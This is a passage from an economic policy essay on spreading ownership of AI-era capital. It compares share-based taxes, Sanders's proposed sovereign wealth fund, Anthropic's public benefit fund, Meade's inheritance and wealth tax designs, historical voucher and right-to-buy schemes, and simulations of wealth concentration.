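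### Taking tax in shares

A cash tax on wealth forces some owners to sell assets, and founders of private companies may struggle to find buyers. The state can avoid forcing sales by accepting shares instead of cash. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, proposed such a scheme, the American Equity Fund, in *Moore's Law for Everything* (2021). Companies above a certain size would give the fund shares worth 2.5 per cent of their market value every year, landowners would pay 2.5 per cent of the value of their land in cash, and every adult citizen would receive an equal part of both.

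Altman valued American companies at $50 trillion and privately held land at $30 trillion, and expected both to double in ten years. A 2.5 per cent tax on $160 trillion would raise $4 trillion, or $16,000 for each of the 250 million adults he assumed. He promised only about $13,500 because he expected the tax itself to lower the value of companies and land by 15 per cent. That leaves $136 trillion, which yields $3.4 trillion, or $13,600 each before rounding.

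The arithmetic is correct given the assumptions, but Altman counted the value of all companies, including the small ones that would be exempt. Only about $8,500 of the money, less than two thirds, comes from companies, and the rest comes from a land tax. The 2.5 per cent rate is also high, since it takes half the return on an investment that earns 5 per cent a year. Within about 27 years, the original owners of a company would own only half of it.

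Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a one-time 50 per cent tax, payable in stock, on AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales (Roll Call, *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders*, 2026). Companies with other lines of business would have to separate them from AI so that the tax fell only on the AI part. Sanders argues that the public should share in the profits because AI systems are built on what writers, artists and everyone else have produced (Zuckerman, *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, 2026). That is a fair argument for some public claim, but it doesn't explain why the claim should be 50 per cent, or why it should belong only to Americans when the training data came from the whole world.

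Sanders's Senate office values the fund at $7 trillion, or about $26,000 for each adult, in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. The bill authorises Congress to spend 5 per cent of the shares' average market value each year, which is $350 billion at that valuation. If all of it were paid out in cash, each adult would get about $1,300. Divided among all residents, it would come to about $1,000 each, which matches Sanders's estimate. But the money is also meant for health care, education and housing, so the payments could be smaller.

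The fund may not be able to pay this much. It could not sell its shares, so the money would have to come from dividends, and Sanders acknowledged to reporters that many AI firms are not profitable. Large American companies have lately paid dividends of a little over 1 per cent of their share price. At 1.2 per cent, a $7 trillion fund would collect $84 billion a year, or about $310 per adult. Sanders's office argues that if share prices fell, the companies would bear the losses and the government would not. This is right in that taxpayers would not have bought the shares, but the public's half would still lose value along with everyone else's.

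Meade had considered a one-off levy of this sort and saw a dilemma. People must believe that the state won't repeat the levy, or they will stop building up capital. They will believe this only if the levy is so large that no second one is needed, and a levy that large is very hard to carry out. A 50 per cent stake may be large enough, but companies that don't exist yet pose a problem. If the law exempts them, ownership of the next generation of AI will be as concentrated as before, and if it applies to them as they grow, every founder can expect to lose half.

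### Gifts of shares

In October 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced a voluntary scheme in *Investing in the public benefit* (2026). If stockholders approve, the company would commit 5 per cent of its shares to an Anthropic Public Benefit Fund. The board could add another 2 per cent for every 50 per cent rise in the company's value above a set baseline.

Anthropic wholly owns the company that serves as the fund, and citizens get neither shares nor a right to payments. Anthropic wrote only that it "might explore" large donations to nonprofits or "direct distributions to specific populations". A week after the announcement, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Proposes Putting 5% of Shares Into Public Benefit Fund* (2026) reported that the recipients and governance were still undecided. In this debate's terms, the fund is philanthropy, although it could move closer to universal basic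 capital if Anthropic gave the shares themselves to the public.

The amounts are small when spread over a country. Anthropic listed on the stock market in November at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion and ended its first day at about $1.75 trillion, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). The 5 per cent of its stock committed to a public benefit fund would equal a one-time payment of about $280 per American adult at the listing price, or $325 at the closing price. The founders have separately pledged to donate 80 per cent of their wealth, and the company matches shares that employees pledge. Anthropic says these commitments together will direct roughly 20 per cent of its shares to the "public good", according to ABC News' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* (2026).

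The step-up clause could matter more than the 5 per cent, depending on how one counts the steps. If Anthropic's value rose to ten times the baseline and each step required a 50 per cent rise over the previous one, there would be five steps and the fund could reach 15 per cent. If each step were instead a rise of half the baseline, there would be eighteen steps and the fund could reach 41 per cent. Either way, the board could choose to add nothing, and no citizen could sue.

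The table divides each scheme among 270 million adults, except for the stakes, which go to one age group at a time.

| Scheme | Amount per adult | What the recipient holds |
|---|---|---|
| Ackerman and Alstott | $80,000 in 1999 money, once | Cash |
| Altman | About $12,600 a year, a decade on | Shares and cash |
| Sanders | A $26,000 stake, paying $1,300 a year at 5% or about $1,000 at 4% | A claim on a public fund |
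| Anthropic | About $280, once, if it all went to American adults | Nothing yet |

### Personal accounts or a public fund

Once the state has raised the capital, it can put shares into each citizen's account or keep them in a social wealth fund, a publicly owned investment fund whose returns go to citizens as payments or services. Meade thought each arrangement had an advantage the other lacked.

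His case for private property was that it gives people security and independence as well as income. Someone with £1,000 a year and £10,000 in the bank is better off than someone with the same income and no savings. His case for public ownership was that the state could use the profits from its capital to pay the same benefits at lower tax rates, which would do less harm to people's incentives.

To show that the case for private property has a limit, Meade imagined a government that printed £1 million of national debt for every citizen and taxed each of them enough to cover the interest. Everybody would be a millionaire with the same net income as before. But the tax would take nearly every pound they earned, so nobody would bother to work and the economy would stop. The best mix lies somewhere between that and no private property. Meade admitted he couldn't say where, but he had a hunch that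 Britain needed more public ownership, with the remaining private property spread more evenly.

He measured public ownership net of debt:

$$\text{net public share} = \frac{K_s - D}{K}$$

Here *K* is all the country's productive property, *K<sub>s</sub>* is the part the state manages and *D* is the national debt. In 1964 the British state managed £21 billion of the £50 billion total, or 42 per cent, but it owed £28 billion, so its net share of the property was minus 14 per cent.

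Zuckerman notes that economists on the left and right object to an American wealth fund because a government running a deficit would have to borrow to create it. In this formula, borrowing a dollar to buy a dollar of shares raises *K<sub>s</sub>* and *D* by the same amount, so the net share doesn't change. The state then gains only if the shares earn more than the interest, which is the same bet Kelso made, but on a national scale. A tax paid in shares does raise the net share, and so does the budget surplus Meade wanted to get from an annual wealth tax. He didn't mind if the rich paid that tax out of their savings, because the state would save the money instead.

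Norway avoided the problem by starting with oil revenue. Its fund now holds over $2 trillion, more than $390,000 per citizen by Zuckerman's figures, invested in thousands of companies around the world. Sanders's fund would be about three times as large but would hold only about $21,000 per resident, all of it in one industry.

OpenAI's *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) calls for a "public wealth fund" that would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth, including people with no investments. The Berggruen Institute, a Los Angeles think tank, leans towards personal ownership instead. Under its version of universal basic capital, every citizen would build up their own investments, and its writers have cited Australia's compulsory retirement accounts as a model. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has also mentioned "universal capital accounts" as one option, alongside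 a tax-funded basic income.

### Edmundson's case for public ownership

Followers of Rawls may not be able to accept a mix. In *Fair Value of Political Liberty and Ownership of the Means of Production*, Edmundson argues that Rawls's principles rule out private ownership of the largest productive assets, even if the law tries to spread it widely.

Edmundson's argument depends on Rawls's view that a just constitution must "guarantee" the fair value of the political liberties. A property-owning democracy lets private people own major industries and relies on later legislatures to keep that ownership dispersed. If the legislatures fail, the owners gain the political power to stop anyone from correcting the failure. Edmundson thinks prudent framers would refuse that risk and put the "commanding heights" of the economy under public ownership from the start. Small-scale production could stay private,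 and markets could still set prices.

By his argument, Rawlsians must either accept liberal socialism or relax the guarantee, and relaxing it gives up Rawls's main reason for rejecting the welfare state.

A defender of dispersed ownership can reply that the constitution could require dispersal, for instance by capping the share of any major company that one person may control. That would answer the complaint about leaving the matter to legislatures. The defender can add that public ownership carries a similar danger, because the officials who run the commanding heights also have far more influence than other citizens. According to Edmundson, Thomas denies that Rawls meant the two systems as exclusive alternatives, so a society could have some of each.

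Edmundson seems right that a constitution shouldn't count on future lawmakers to undo a concentration of power that could capture them. But his remedy, public ownership of the economy's commanding heights, looks less safe for AI. In an AI economy, those would presumably be the largest data centres and the leading models. A government that owned them would control much of the country's production and a large part of what its citizens read, as well as the police and the army.

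### The state as a shareholder in AI companies

Sanders wants the public to have voting shares so that it can stop AI developments that would harm people. The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act bill summary* provides for seven commissioners, nominated by the president from a list supplied by Congress and confirmed by the Senate. They would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. These aims will often conflict. A company that replaces a million workers may pay larger dividends, and the commissioners would have to choose between protecting those workers and increasing the fund's income.

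Government ownership could also weaken regulation. Zuckerman suspects that AI companies may welcome the government as a shareholder because it would then have reasons to go easy on them and to protect them from Chinese competitors. The government would be strongly tempted to go easy, because if a safety rule reduced the companies' value by 10 per cent, Sanders's fund would lose $700 billion, or about $2,600 per adult.

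This objection also applies to personal accounts, because voters who own AI shares directly would lose the same money and might punish the politicians who passed the rule. Diversification weakens the conflict, since a fund or an account that holds the whole market loses much less when one industry falls, and may gain if the rule prevents harm to other industries. Giving up the shares' voting rights, or leaving them to independent managers, would limit political interference, but it would also give up most of the control over companies that Sanders wants from the shares.

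These considerations favour a public fund as the first holder of any shares the state takes. Large stakes in a few companies, some of them unlisted, are hard to divide among 270 million accounts and risky for a household to rely on. The fund should be free to sell them gradually and buy a broad range of assets, which Sanders's bill would forbid. It could then pay part of its returns into personal accounts, so that citizens build up the independence Meade valued, and use the rest for public services that would otherwise need higher taxes. The accounts would grow slowly, since someone who received $1,000 a year, earned a 5 per cent return and withdrew nothing would have about $33,000 after twenty years.

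## Keeping ownership from concentrating again

Suppose a government has given every citizen some shares. Some people will sell theirs, some will invest badly and a few will do very well, so ownership could drift back towards where it started. How fast this happens depends on how quickly small fortunes grow compared with large ones. Meade wrote the yearly growth rate of a fortune, *k*, as

$$k = \frac{S(E + VK)}{K}$$

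where *K* is the property a person owns, *E* is what the person earns from work, *V* is the rate of return on the property and *S* is the share of total income the person saves. Some invented figures show what is at stake:

| | Property | Earnings | Return | Share saved | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working household | $20,000 | $50,000 | 3% | 5% | 12.7% |
| Same household without work | $20,000 | None | 3% | 5% | 0.15% |
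| Large fortune | $100 million | Negligible | 8% | 60% | 4.8% |

The working household is catching up only because its wages are large compared with what it owns. If its wages stay at $50,000, it stops gaining on the large fortune once its property is worth about $54,000. Without wages, its property hardly grows.

Meade expected earnings to narrow the wealth gap between rich and poor, since even a very high salary adds little to an enormous fortune. Investment returns widen the gap, because small savers in Britain earned much less on their money than rich people did. He could not say whether saving narrows or widens it, since the rich can afford to save more but have less need to. Inheritance would break up fortunes over time if the rich didn't mostly marry each other.

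Meade doubted that a multi-millionaire could get a better return than a millionaire, but Trammell and Patel cite contrary evidence from Piketty. Between 1980 and 2010, the largest American university endowments earned outsized returns, and returns were higher for endowments that started larger. Piketty attributes this to large funds being able to hire better managers and buy into a wider range of investments.

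Automation can also raise returns in general, which *Uneven Growth* (Moll, Rachel and Restrepo, 2022) identifies as a separate way for it to increase inequality. AI could therefore shrink the term in Meade's equation that helps small fortunes and increase the one that helps large fortunes. In the United States, the poorer half of households already hold less than 3 per cent of wealth and the top tenth hold 59 per cent, according to a 2026 speech published by the Bank for International Settlements.

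A government could try to protect wages by taxing automation out of existence, but in Bayraktar's favourable scenario that would throw away the large gain in output. An equal yearly payment is a better remedy, because it enters the equation exactly where earnings did. But the household without work would need $18,600 a year to keep pace with the large fortune if it still saved only 5 per cent, and the payment would have to rise as its property grew. Much less is enough if the state pays into an account that reinvests everything. A deposit of $1,000 a year makes the household's $20,000 grow by 8 per cent, whereas $8,000 in cash makes it grow by about 2 per cent. For spreading ownership, then, how much of a payment people save can matter more than how large it is. (People who need the money for rent would still prefer the $8,000.)

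### Unequal returns in a simulated economy

In *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy*, Wossnig (2026) models 2,000 households over 600 periods as machines take over about 95 per cent of tasks. Returns on wealth vary across households with a standard deviation of five percentage points, and households with high returns in one period tend to have high returns in the next. A few households die each period, and newcomers with little wealth replace them.

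With no government, the Gini coefficient for wealth settles at about 0.63, and the richest 1 per cent own about 24 per cent of wealth. That share depends heavily on how much returns differ, rising from about 12 per cent when their standard deviation is three points to about 39 per cent when it is seven.

In this model, workers save part of their wages and buy shares, which stops wealth from accumulating without limit. Wossnig sets the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour at 0.6, so human work remains essential and workers keep earning wages. Transformative AI might end those wages, and concentration could then exceed these figures.

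Wossnig also tried different taxes. An annual wealth tax of 1 per cent lowers the Gini coefficient from 0.63 to about 0.19, and a 2 per cent tax lowers it to about 0.15. Higher rates don't reduce it further and drive more wealth offshore. An income tax that pays for a universal basic income leaves the coefficient at about 0.58. Cash payments therefore may not replace wages in Meade's equation, since only the part that people save adds to their property.

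The wealth tax looks better in Wossnig's model than it would in practice. Households in the model hand over shares at book value, and this never lowers share prices, so Wossnig treats the size of the effect as an upper bound. The state also ends up owning most of the capital. Households become more equal partly because together they own less of the economy. Unless the state passes the shares on, the result is closer to liberal socialism than to a property-owning democracy.

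### Taxes and rules that keep working

O'Neill objects to one-off grants for the same reason. Ackerman and Alstott's $80,000 stake makes people more equal at the "starting gate", but he says capital can become concentrated again afterwards. At the invented rates above, a person without work who kept the whole $80,000 invested would have about $84,000 after thirty years, while the $100 million fortune would have grown to $408 million. The fortune would have gone from 1,250 times the size of the stake to almost 4,900 times. O'Neill concludes that a property-owning democracy needs lasting policies to spread capital, limit what families can pass on and keep money out of politics.

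Meade compared four ways of setting the inheritance tax rate. He insisted that each would also have to cover gifts between living people, since otherwise the rich could avoid the tax by giving their money away before they died.

| What the rate depends on | What it encourages | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the whole estate | Nothing in particular | One heir and a hundred heirs face the same total bill |
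| Size of each gift or bequest | Dividing the estate | The heirs may all be rich, and one heir can receive a fortune in instalments |
| The gift plus the recipient's existing wealth | Giving to people who own little | People who have saved pay more than people who have not |
| Everything the recipient has received in gifts and bequests | Giving to people who have received little | People who made their own fortunes still pay a low rate on a first gift |

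Meade illustrates the second design with an estate of £1 million. A single heir might pay 80 per cent, while a hundred heirs receiving £10,000 each might pay 6 per cent. He included the fourth design in his programme because it gives the rich a reason to spread their wealth without penalising heirs for building up savings. It requires the tax office to keep a register of gifts, but not to value everything the recipient owns.

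Trusts are a weak point because trustees may not decide for decades who gets the money. Meade suggested restricting such trusts, taxing the money when it reaches someone, or taxing it at a high fixed rate when the trust is set up.

An annual wealth tax acts sooner. If the owner of the $100 million fortune pays a 2 per cent tax entirely out of savings, the fortune's growth falls from 4.8 to 2.8 per cent a year. Meade preferred taxing the value of property to taxing the income from it, because an income tax falls most heavily on successful risk-taking, while a wealth tax takes as much from idle cash as from a thriving company of equal value. But officials have to value everyone's property regularly, which is hard for AI companies whose shares do not trade on a market.

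Governments can also restrict what citizens do with their shares. The ban on selling or accumulating holdings that Growiec and colleagues favour would stop people from selling cheaply to the rich. But people who can't sell their shares or borrow against them lose much of the independence that Meade hoped property would bring. The economist John Roemer's 1994 plan for a market socialist economy, which Growiec and colleagues compare to universal basic capital, offers a compromise. Citizens would receive coupons to invest in mutual funds and could move between funds, but could not exchange the coupons for cash.

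The investment trusts in Meade's programme would give small owners some of the higher returns that large owners get, because specialists would choose the investments and spread the risk. The trusts would also give their managers a great deal of power over other people's property.

### What happened when governments handed out assets

From 1992, Russia gave each citizen a privatisation voucher with a face value of 10,000 roubles, about 148 million in all. People could exchange their vouchers for shares in state companies, put them into investment funds or sell them. Many sold, at street prices mostly between $4 and $20. At $10 each, all the vouchers were worth about $1.5 billion, a tiny sum for a claim on much of Russian industry. Managers and workers could also buy a majority of their own firm on easy terms, and managers often ended up in control.

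Ownership in Russia also became concentrated because, in 1995, the government let a few bankers acquire large stakes in some of the best oil and metals companies through loans for shares, a programme separate from the vouchers. The Russian case is therefore poor evidence that wide ownership always collapses. It does suggest that people sell cheaply when they are short of money and can't tell what an asset is worth. Workers who have just lost their jobs to AI and received shares in return might well be in the same position.

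Czech citizens paid about a week's wages for a book of vouchers, and around six million took part in the first round, in 1992. They placed more than 70 per cent of their voucher points with investment funds, some of which had promised enormous returns. Weak laws then allowed some managers to move assets out of the companies they controlled, a practice Czechs called tunnelling, so citizens could lose most of the value of shares they still held. Meade's pooled funds could face the same risk, which suggests that rules on managers need to be in place before citizens receive their shares.

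Britain's right to buy did better at creating owners. English councils have sold about two million homes to their tenants since 1980, at discounts that eventually reached 70 per cent for some flats. Many buyers gained wealth they could never have saved from their wages. But a 2017 survey of councils by the magazine *Inside Housing* found that about 40 per cent of the flats they had sold were let to private tenants. Home ownership in England peaked at about 71 per cent in 2003 and later fell to around 65 per cent. One-off discounted sales helped one generation of tenants but left later ones with fewer council homes to rent or buy. If a government handed out AI shares once, with no limit on resale, people born later could miss out in the same way.

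Unlike the council houses, Child Trust Funds were locked until their owners reached adulthood. The British government opened accounts for children born between September 2002 and early January 2011, usually with £250, or £500 for poorer families, and nobody could normally withdraw the money until the child turned 18. This prevented most early withdrawals, but many of the owners lost track of their accounts. In 2024 the tax authority counted about 670,000 young adults who had not claimed theirs, worth on average about £2,200 each, or nearly £1.5 billion in total. A scheme of AI capital accounts would need a way to locate owners automatically, perhaps through the tax or benefits system.

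A new government ended the scheme for later births but let children keep the accounts they already had. Alaskans have a claim on a public fund instead of accounts of their own, and the state can cut what they receive. Alaska has saved part of its oil revenue in the Alaska Permanent Fund since the 1970s and has paid residents a yearly dividend since 1982. In 2016, with the state short of money, the governor vetoed about half of the dividend, leaving each resident $1,022. The state's supreme court upheld the cut in 2017, ruling that the dividend depends on a yearly appropriation like other spending. The 2025 dividend was $1,000, the same as in 1982, although prices had more than tripled.

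Nobody bought up the Alaska fund, which was worth over $80 billion by then. The state constitution protects the fund's principal but not the dividend, and politicians used much of the income to run the government. Alaskans still benefited from that spending and from paying no state income tax. But a public fund that owned AI shares could avoid reconcentration and still fail to give citizens a reliable income. Paying part of the returns into personal accounts each year would limit the damage, since a later government could stop new payments more easily than it could seize old ones.

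### What transformative AI makes harder

Shareholders may own a company without controlling it. Founders of technology companies often hold shares with extra votes. Mark Zuckerberg, for example, has a majority of the votes at Meta with only about an eighth of its shares. Meade's calculations would not reveal this problem, because he measured who ultimately received the income from property, not who managed it. The problem matters a great deal for O'Neill's case, because his best argument for spreading capital is that it would spread power over production.

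The problem could get worse if companies let AI systems make most of their decisions. Growiec and colleagues consider a future in which autonomous AI keeps the proceeds of its own work, and they note that this would have the same effect on inequality among a country's people as foreign ownership.

A government can partly address this by accepting only shares with full voting rights and letting a public fund vote them on citizens' behalf. It would then have to stop the fund's managers from becoming a new elite. Citizens would probably still have little say over any particular company, so the government would also have to rely heavily on limits on political spending and laws on what AI companies may do. Dividends from shares without votes would still achieve much of what Meade wanted.

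Speed is a harder problem for his programme, because inheritance taxes are due only when someone dies or makes a gift, and AI might concentrate wealth within a few years. If a large fortune earns 20 per cent a year and its owner saves 90 per cent of that, it grows by 18 per cent a year and is about 143 times as large after thirty years. An 80 per cent inheritance tax would then leave the heirs with about 29 times the original fortune. An annual wealth tax of 2 per cent would still let the fortune grow about 86-fold over the same period.

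The best response is for a citizens' fund to own part of the companies before they grow. If the fund holds a fifth of all shares and grows as fast as the other owners' holdings, it keeps its fifth however fast the companies grow. Its share would fall if it paid out a larger proportion of its holdings than the other owners spend of theirs. With the same 20 per cent return, a fund that paid out 5 per cent of its value each year would grow by 15 per cent, and its share would fall to about a tenth after thirty years. A yearly levy of only 0.6 per cent on the other owners' holdings, paid to the fund in shares, would keep it at a fifth. This works only if the fund starts early and the levy covers new companies, including those that are not on the stock market.

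Most countries have no leading AI company to take shares in. Wossnig models such a country, using Britain as the example. In the model, a foreign firm supplies the AI and charges well above cost. The excess, about 13 per cent of the country's output, goes abroad as licence fees, which local companies deduct from their taxable profits. If the firm spends this money on local assets, it ends up owning about 70 per cent of the country's capital stock. A domestic wealth tax can't reach the foreign owner, but a 10 per cent levy on AI revenue reduces its share to 51 per cent, and a 30 per cent tax on the licence fees, returned to residents in equal amounts, reduces it to 40 per cent.

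These numbers rest on strong assumptions. Wossnig chose the size of the excess charge as an illustration. The 70 per cent figure assumes that the foreign firm can spend its money only on local assets, when it could also buy British goods or take the money home. A 30 per cent tax on licence fees is also more than tax treaties usually allow. The more reliable finding is that a country importing its AI needs taxes on what foreign companies earn there, because taxes on its own residents' wealth will miss most of the gain.

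Growiec and colleagues mention a proposal to base each company's contribution to a citizens' fund on its sales in the country, so that companies would gain less by moving their headquarters. A public fund can also buy shares in foreign AI companies, as Norway's does. That would give citizens a stake in future growth, but at the full market price, while a country that taxes its own companies in shares gets its stake for free. Companies might also threaten to leave a small market, so groups of countries would probably get better terms than a single country.

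Meade also worried that able and enterprising people would move to countries that left large fortunes alone. He thought this would force some governments to reform more slowly, and he hoped that liberal countries would reform at roughly the same pace, because otherwise they might restrict movement across borders. The estimate Wossnig uses suggests that each percentage point of wealth tax reduces the number of very wealthy residents by about 2 per cent. That loss is manageable at low rates, but the estimate is based on past taxes, and the owners of a few AI companies could take a much larger part of the tax base with them if they left.
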